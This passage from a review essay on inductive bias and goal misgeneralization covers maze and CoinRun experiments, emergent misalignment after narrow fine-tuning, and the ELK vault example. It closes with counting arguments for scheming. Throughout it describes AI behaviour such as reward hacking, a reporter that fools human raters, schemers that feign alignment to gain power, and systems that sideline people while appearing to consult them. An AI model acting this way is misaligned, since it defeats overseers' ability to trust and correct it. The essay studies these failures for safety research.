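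Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this pattern. The clearest was in finding tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on samples from the hospitals used in training ranged from about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern.

*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes 1,000 correctly labelled images, in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, on which models that do better on CIFAR-10 tend to do worse. Among fine-tuned CLIP models, however, those that did better on CIFAR-10 also did better on these images, which suggests that broader pretraining can change which features a model uses.

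The exception most relevant to double descent occurs when networks fit label noise. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to identify objects in satellite images, using data arranged so that the region predicted the object. When the labels were clean, networks that did better on ordinary data also did better on the changed data. When the researchers corrupted many labels and the networks fit them all exactly, networks that did better on ordinary data did worse on the changed data. The relationship was positive again, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller width kept networks from fitting all the noise. It reversed in a similar way for digits with misleading colours once there was enough label noise.

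In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, training on more data with noisy labels raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on the changed data. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the model fits them by putting weight on more of the irrelevant features. Shifting many of those features together can then change the model's answer.

Developers may find it hard to tell in advance which pattern applies to their own model, because the usual methods of predicting accuracy on new data without labels are least reliable when shortcuts are involved. One method measures how often separately trained networks agree. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement tracks accuracy almost perfectly when there is no spurious correlation, but makes accuracy look too high when there is one. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of such methods and found that they fail when the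 groups in the data come from a strong spurious correlation, but work reasonably well on groups without one.

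## Experiments on which goal a trained model pursues

An agent that pursues a proxy goal in new conditions can do more harm than one that acts at random, because it still has its skills. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They thought it requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks have both, so they expected the outcome to depend mainly on inductive bias. They expected this bias to favour proxies that are simpler for the network to learn, or that the agent encounters more often than the reward.

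The best-known agent trained by Langosco and colleagues plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour, and larger shares reduced it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this kind of agent to explain how misalignment can arise.

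Two of Langosco and colleagues' other tasks took place in mazes. The first was an earlier version of the task with cheese in the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though location was now an imperfect guide. In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

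In another task, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible had worked well there.

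The agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the two learned different proxies. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and the highest value to standing just in front of the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic's values were therefore a misleading guide to what the agent would do.

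### Cases without reinforcement learning

Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the problem does not depend on reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each, the model was given an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknowns and asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but for an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked a redundant question like "What's 6?" The examples fitted both a rule of asking for whatever is missing and a rule of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt did not change the model's weights, so its tendency to follow the second rule must have come from earlier training.

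Shah and colleagues' other language-model case is less certain. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. They suggest that the model had learned to be informative because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rated such advice highly.

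They also found that an agent can misgeneralize even when its training data contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. In a small grid world, the agent earned reward for eating apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although only apples had earned it reward in training. Training on 100-step episodes, some of which included time without monsters, fixed the problem.

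### The same training, different goals

The choice of a yellow gem over a red line suggests that colour is simpler than shape for the network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent in the original test made line objects invisible about half of the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

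They redrew the objects in pure colours and used a smaller maze, which cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. Then they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups still moved through the maze competently.

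The explanation lies in how the agents receive colours. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both, and the line also has the familiar shape. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. This choice explained 56 per cent of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so some of the preference has another cause.

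Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

These results are a problem for any argument that training always selects the simplest goal. The architecture, the optimizer and the rules for generating levels were the same in every run, so a measure of simplicity based on those would rank the possible goals in the same order each time. If training always selected the simplest, all 100 agents would have learned the same goal. It is plausible that the red and green grids are about equally simple and that chance broke the tie. In that case, simplicity doesn't determine which goal the agent learns, and two equally simple goals can have very different consequences.

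The weaker claim that simpler goals are more probable may still be true. Suppose that only two goals fit the training data and that their probabilities fall as 2^(−K), the pattern that Mingard and colleagues found for the functions of small networks. A goal one bit longer than the other would then appear in a third of runs, and a goal nine bits longer in about one run in 513. One odd agent among 512 is consistent with a nine-bit difference. But developers of the largest models can't afford hundreds of runs, and a single run does not show what other runs would have produced.

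### Training on the worst levels

If a few separating cases can correct a goal, a developer needs to know how many are enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal answer. Let V(π; θ) be the average return of a policy π in level θ under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's regret in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

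regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A level separates the two goals by C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result under the intended goal. It does not separate them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A share α of the training levels separate the goals by C, as do a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in use. The remaining levels do not separate them.

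Ordinary training brings the average return to within a small margin ε of the maximum. By the first theorem, if α, the share of training levels that separate the goals, is no larger than ε, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly in use and earns a return there more than βC below the maximum. Such a policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels separate the goals and training gets within 2 per cent of the best average, it can produce a policy that always follows the proxy. With β = 1 and C = 0.5, that policy loses more than half of the possible return in use.

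Minimax training instead minimizes a policy's regret under the worst choice of levels. In the simplest version of the setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and the minimum is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in use. In the example, the proxy policy has a regret of more than 0.5 on some separating levels, far above the permitted 0.02, so it fails the criterion however rare those levels are.

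The experiments used three grid worlds. In two of them a mouse looked for cheese, which in training usually lay in a corner in one world and on a dish in the other. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents followed the proxy goal until the share of levels that separated it from the intended goal reached about 10 per cent in the corner and keys tasks and about 1 per cent in the dish task. The theorem does not predict this difference, because it describes which policies training could return and does not model inductive bias. The network may learn some proxies more easily than others.

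The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those more often. In the corner task, agents trained with each of these methods learned the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels separated the goals. The best method also made small random edits to stored levels and computed regret exactly, using a program that solved each maze. It was robust in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

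However, exact regret is rarely available, so the practical methods estimate it from the best return the agent has achieved in a level. In the keys task, agents rarely did well by chance in the separating levels, so the estimate was too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that separating levels exist, or that edits can create them, and that the reward is correct there. A developer who has never thought of a situation may not have given the training program any way to generate it.

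### Goals learned one after another

Most modern AI systems are trained in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how a goal learned earlier affects one learned later. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had not appeared in training.

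The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the original yellow-gem result. Both studies used convolutional networks in mazes, so whether colour is simpler than shape for such networks depends on how the experimenters draw the objects and present them to the agent.

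Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target by changing the feature values as little as possible. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 1 and all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn.

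| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the red ring already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because red has acquired value. Training divides the remaining 0.5 between red and ring. An agent with these values would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though the ring was its most recent goal. The same arithmetic applies to linear regression, where gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. The goal that fits "most simply" therefore depends on what the agent had learned before.

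The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. They trained each agent with a single seed, so it is unclear how much of the rest is due to chance.

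### Narrow training, broad effects

The same question is much larger for language models, because fine-tuning starts from everything a model learned in pretraining. In a setup closely related to CoinRun, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was right every time, but the model learned to choose by position, and its written reasoning no longer matched the option it selected.

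In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on examples of insecure code. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Other groups got similar results by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. In December 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues described a wider family of such effects, in which narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data leads to broader behaviour elsewhere.

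A model trained on insecure code could learn to write such code and otherwise stay as it was, or it could become more harmful in general. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, so inductive bias again determines which one the model learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. This isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, since the training examples are themselves harmful.

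Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the causes of broad misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data. It usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They then trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would lead to a less broadly misaligned solution. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. The schedule may not matter much, or all the schedules they tried may have led to the same kind of solution.

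The original model mattered more. A simple statistical model based on the original model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in how well-behaved the later answers were. The data also mattered. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum caused broad misalignment, and even the most upvoted answers caused a smaller amount. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its safety training rather than learning to be harmful.

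Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the fine-tuning examples. They measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each question and its average activity on those examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the two were almost unrelated. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because they grouped the questions into bins of up to 20 and reported the layer where the relationship was strongest.

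They also changed the format of the data while keeping the content. They turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and insecure code into a conversation in which someone asks for help. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average, including for the conversations about insecure code, so the fall is not simply because training on advice causes broader misalignment than training on code.

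Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as the adoption of an evil persona. Li and colleagues object that the original model, when told to act as an evil character, gave harmful answers without any such relation to distance. They also found that the internal direction most associated with misalignment differed between training sets. Removing the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. These results are good evidence against a complete change of character that is the same in every case. A partial change, which some questions bring out more readily than others, could still produce the pattern they found.

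### Why pretraining makes some generalizations cheap

A linear example shows how earlier training could favour the broad solution. Suppose that pretraining gave a model two features that fine-tuning can use. The broad feature represents harmful answers of any kind and has size 3 on every question. The narrow feature represents harmful code and has size 1 on coding questions and zero elsewhere. Fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1 on coding questions. As in the earlier example with an intended feature and a proxy, the smallest change to the weights puts more on the larger feature, with 0.3 on the broad feature and 0.1 on the narrow one. This change also raises the output by 0.9 on every other question. If the broad feature had size 1 and the narrow feature had size 3 on coding questions, the output elsewhere would rise by only 0.1.

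The narrow solution is possible in the first case, but it requires a squared change ten times as large. Adding other questions with their original answers to the training data would force the model to learn the narrow solution.

Testing the effect of pretraining directly requires controlling it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this by training a small language model from scratch on artificial data. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence, and they arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned. They first taught the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned one for a single task and topic.

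The change spread further across topics for tasks that the model had already learned well. This may be because the model handles such a task the same way for every topic, so changing it for one topic changes it for all. For a hard task, the change also spread further when the pretraining data contained a larger share of misaligned answers. The evidence is limited, since it comes from only six tasks and a small model, but the two answers had no moral content, so it shows that a change can spread broadly without a concept of evil.

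Experiments with ordinary language models also showed that the kind of request mattered more than the subject. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers in medicine, finance or sport, for tasks such as giving advice or summarizing. Harmful behavior spread easily between subjects within the same task, but less from one task to another. Retraining the models on good answers for almost any one task and subject removed most of the misalignment across all tasks and subjects, perhaps because the original safety training had left its own broad solution nearby.

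Pretraining can also attract a model to things that no later reward encouraged it to pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language-model agents in grid worlds with a stated goal. Keys that opened nothing still influenced the agents' routes, perhaps because keys in games usually mean progress. The agents probably learned this attraction from text, unlike the keys-and-chests agent, which learned it from reward.

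### From behaviour to goals

In all these experiments, researchers infer a goal from behaviour, and even a simple measurement can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent that had trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it lay elsewhere, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava on the way to the right, rather than from pursuing the coin.

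Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal from a list with its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, the path of an agent heading for the goal's old position was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. The path of an agent that got stuck was more than ten times as probable if the agent was following a fixed rule. However, the test requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

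Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour alone, without requiring the model to contain any representation of a goal. This definition is enough to identify a failure but is less useful for predicting the next one. For example, "move right" and "go to the wall" matched the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until a test with a permeable wall distinguished them.

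The experiments also provide little evidence of how often goals go wrong in practice, because researchers designed most of the tasks to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues called for studies of how this failure changes with scale, but few later studies vary model size, and none of those described here tracks a model's goal across an interpolation threshold. The maze agents usually meet new levels throughout training, so they never fit a fixed set exactly. Fine-tuning repeats a fixed and often small set of examples, which makes it a better setting for studying this threshold. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closest by tracking misalignment as training loss fell, but they did not look for a threshold or enlarge the model past one.

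## The hope that the intended goal is the simplest one

If training tends to produce simple solutions, this could help designers, provided that the goal they intend is simpler than the other goals that fit the same data. Several AI safety proposals depend on this condition. Most work on whether it holds consists of proofs and thought experiments rather than training runs.

### Working out what a person wants

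Instead of writing down a goal, designers could have an AI system infer it from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so the system has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour would solve this problem.

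Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. The person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

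Take someone who keeps losing at chess. At least five explanations fit every move:

| Explanation | What the reward function values | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | winning | tries to win, but has particular weaknesses |
| Indifferent | nothing | makes these moves whatever the reward |
| Always successful | making exactly these moves | picks the move with the highest score |
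| Always unsuccessful | avoiding exactly these moves | picks the move with the lowest score |
| Reversed | losing | pursues the opposite of its reward, with the same weaknesses |

The three in the middle are degenerate, since they only restate the behaviour. They are also about as short as any explanation can be. Let K be description length, and let c be the length of a few short instructions, such as "apply the planner to the reward". Applying the planner to the reward recovers the policy, so for every pair that fits,

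K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

Short instructions also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so for those pairs

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c

The reasonable explanation needs more information, because it has to specify which moves are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person, so the policy alone does not determine them.

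If these judgements add 1,000 bits to the length of the policy and c is 50, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes a degenerate explanation at least 2^950 times as probable as the reasonable one. The reversed explanation is a separate problem because it differs from the reasonable one only by an instruction to change two signs. Length can therefore hardly distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

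Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about the degenerate and reversed pairs for any language in which the basic instructions are short. They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, though they give good arguments for it. Penalising computing time as well does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the reward or only the planner does not help either, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner.

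Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about inferring a person's goal, not about which goal a network learns from reward, but the same ambiguity arises when researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could have been pursuing the wall competently or the coin very badly, and people choose the first explanation because they assume something about how agents fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions of this kind to infer a person's goal, and people seem to share them when they judge one another.

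Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his manner that he will. Her reasoning would show which, but only to someone who knew what each step referred to.

### Training a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) looks for a way to use a model's internal workings without first understanding them. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what a camera will show. Some plans would tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even if a thief took the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

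The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply training answers only for situations that people understand. Two kinds of reporter would fit all these answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it would report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

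If some training answers contain human errors, the human simulator fits the data better. If none do, the two reporters fit equally well, and the inductive bias decides between them. Christiano and colleagues tried to find a penalty that would favour the translator. For each penalty, they looked for a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

A human simulator needs a long description because it has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the simulator's length stays the same as the predictor grows, because it depends only on people. The translator's length depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents a room as atoms instead of objects, the rule for counting the people in it becomes much longer. A length penalty could therefore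 select the translator for a small predictor and the simulator for a large one, which is a problem for the idea that a preference for short descriptions makes larger models safer.

A penalty on computing time might work better. The simulator has to reason from the video each time, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. However, in a predictor with 10^13 internal variables, looking things up could take longer than reasoning as a person would. The translator would keep its advantage if the training questions required hard enough reasoning from the video. But people must be able to answer those questions, so a simulator may never have to do the hardest reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of questions would work.

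They also considered penalising reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a simulator should have to depend on late results, while a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has located the diamond. Their counterexample is a thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond for ever, and decides later whether to steal the real one. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as either is certain will say that the diamond is safe.

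Another penalty applied to reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator does, because it reads only the plan and the video. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by checking for the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers for any other, which is easy if that predictor has a short description. Penalising inconsistent answers to related questions could favour a reporter that works out what people would find consistent, though Christiano and colleagues considered this objection far from conclusive.

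Making the answers depend on the predictor's internal state is not enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of outside proposals, describes a reporter that uses this state only as a source of random numbers. It uses these numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible after watching the video, and then describes that situation.

These counterexamples show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues trained no models to test this. They thought combinations of penalties were promising, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50 per cent.

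### A short pointer into a pretrained model

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a more optimistic argument. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything about their values, but finding them would take a long and complicated rule. Concepts seem easier to find in trained networks, some of which have a single unit or a simple direction in their internal activity that responds to trees, although nobody trained them to have one.

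Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a tree that matters at a distance. The positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference to anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep only the summary. Wentworth was less sure about human values, because they are properties of people rather than objects like trees, but he still gave a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction would represent them simply.

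In that case, later training on what people want would only need to point to a concept of human values that the model already has, and a pointer can be very short. Pretraining could make broad misalignment easy to learn from insecure code through the same mechanism, but here the mechanism would help the designers.

But designers train models on data about values, such as ratings, and ratings contain systematic mistakes. Wentworth therefore argued that the data must be good enough for human values to predict them well, but too poor for the model to learn how people produce the ratings.

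The scoring method of Marty and colleagues, which adds a rule's length to a penalty for its errors, gives an idea of how wide this window might be. Suppose the ratings are yes-or-no labels and three rules are available.

| Rule | Length in bits | Labels it gets wrong | Cost of errors, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude proxy | 100 | 5 per cent | 0.286 |
| Human values | 200 | 1 per cent | 0.081 |
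| What the raters will say | 1,200 | none | 0 |

Human values give the lowest total between about 490 and 12,400 labels. With more labels, learning the raters' mistakes gives a lower total. But pretraining can shorten the intended goal without making it shorter than its rivals. A model trained on human writing has also learned to predict what people say, so a pointer to the raters' judgements may be short too. If that pointer takes only 250 bits, the upper limit falls to about 620 labels.

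Wentworth did not expect this route to succeed. He put its overall chance of success at about 10 per cent in the short term, and at 10 to 20 per cent even if the model had a simple representation of human values. He thought it would most likely fail because developers would keep trying objectives until a system looked right, and so select for looking right. He also suggested using tools that examine a network's internals to look for the representation directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models are easier to examine because their extra capacity lets them form simpler structures, and they cite double descent as a parallel.

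However, they are much more pessimistic about whether the intended goal is simple. They expect it to involve many special rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. Even if thousands of pages of instructions determine one correct way to behave, a simpler strategy may comply with them in almost every training case, and singular learning theory allows a Bayesian learner to prefer the simpler strategy. Developers could make this worse after training by removing or rounding weights to fit a model on a phone or a robot, since this gives up accuracy for simplicity.

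Some simple patterns in the data may also be dangerous for a model to learn. One is that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Another is that people make worse decisions than a very capable system would, and a system that learned this might sideline them while appearing to consult them.

Work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers trained on small regression problems provides evidence that gradient descent can behave as the theory predicts. Training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. However, the simpler solution was the general one, while the more complex one had memorized the training problems, so the experiment does not show that simple solutions tend to be misaligned.

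The two sides also measure complexity from different starting points. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider everything that aligned behaviour requires, while Wentworth counts only what a pretrained model would still have to learn. Wentworth's measure seems more relevant to fine-tuning, but a pretrained model may also need to learn little more to adopt a strategy that nearly always complies.

### Why simple rules should predict well

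Large networks often predict new cases well, and many researchers attribute this to a preference for simplicity. If they are right, that seems to give some reason to rely on the same preference when networks learn goals. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the explanation has a gap.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in most accounts of why fitting the training data exactly can be harmless. The learning method favors some exact fits over others, the favored ones are simple in some sense, and simple ones predict better. The classical theorems do not support the last step because they are about the size of a class of rules, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual rule. They argue that calling a small norm or a short program "simple" makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an ordinary use of Occam's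 razor.

The Occam bound depends on the length of the rule that training returns, so it can look like the missing theorem. Wilson relies on bounds of this family. One can train a network by any method, compress it, and put its training error and file size into the formula. Lotfi and colleagues used a related bound to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of new CIFAR-10 pictures. Under the simple Occam bound, a rule that made no mistakes on the 50,000 training pictures would have to be about 4,000 bits long to get the same guarantee. Wilson also reports that larger networks can often be stored in less space after training than smaller ones.

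Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. The bound can certify a particular network but does not explain why a network that fits real data should compress so well.

The Occam bound also doesn't explain how fitting noise can be harmless. Suppose that 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. A rule that reproduces every label needs at least about 0.47 bits per example just to record which ones are wrong. This makes the square root in the bound at least 0.40, however large the dataset. So the bound never guarantees an error below 40 per cent, even for a model that fits the noise in narrow spikes and is close to the best possible error of 10 per cent.

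Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, offer a reason why networks that fit real data are compressible. No-free-lunch theorems imply that no learning method does well on every possible problem. But almost all possible datasets are close to random. Fewer than one string of bits in 2^100 can be described in over 100 fewer bits than it contains. Goldblum and colleagues argue that incompressible data are extremely rare in practice, that real problems share much structure, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure. If so, a preference for short descriptions is enough for learning.

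This is a good answer for prediction on ordinary data, and an empirical assumption can be well supported without a theorem. The answer also fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that small networks with a strong preference for simple functions did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. But the assumption is about the data, so it has to hold for each new kind of task.

Wilson also appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the method gives a foundation for Occam's razor. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors will eventually predict any computable pattern, but this holds for any positive weights, including weights that ignore length.

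The mixture is also impossible to compute. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

### From good predictions to the right goal

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways of closing the gap, without endorsing any of them. The most direct is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen defends a related principle, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Even if this is true, what designers want may not be simple. In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall are governed by the same laws, so the simplicity of those laws doesn't determine which one the designers want the agent to reach.

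Another possibility is that data are simple because of how people collect, sort and label them. This could explain why networks find patterns so easily, but it is also a reason for caution about the goals they learn. Data collection can create simple patterns that designers never meant to teach, such as a coin that is always on the right or a rater who is easy to fool.

The last option is to give up on a general principle and justify a bias separately for each kind of task. Batterman and Woodward do this for images, whose statistical regularities seem to suit deep networks. Teney and colleagues found that a preference for simplicity is not useful for every task. A similar argument about goals would have to show that, for a particular network and kind of training, intended goals are usually simpler than the proxies that fit equally well. The maze experiments suggest this would be difficult,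 because whether agents followed colour or shape depended on how the researchers drew the objects.

Evidence that real data are compressible does not help here either, because two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training compress the data equally well. The preference for simplicity that makes a network predict well would then select whichever goal was ten bits shorter, whether it was the intended goal or a proxy. Training cases that separate the two goals would help only if designers could label them correctly, and in the vault example those are the cases in which the camera footage misleads the people labelling them.

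## Counting and simplicity arguments about scheming

A preference for simplicity can select only among goals that fit the training data, and scheming would allow many more goals to fit. A model that directly pursues a proxy goal fits the data only if the proxy leads to the same actions as the intended goal. A schemer behaves well in training to gain power later, so almost any long-term goal could lead it to act as the designers intended. Some researchers use this in a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer, because many more goals would produce a schemer than a model that behaves well for other reasons. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize.

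### Three models that behave alike

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk for AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger argued that machine learning will produce schemers by default. The argument assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the designers want. This rules out models that pursue crude proxies, such as heading for the wall in CoinRun, and leaves three kinds. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever these people want", and works out what that is. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and does what the designers want for as long as that serves its own goal. All three get perfect scores in training, so which one training produces depends on its inductive bias.

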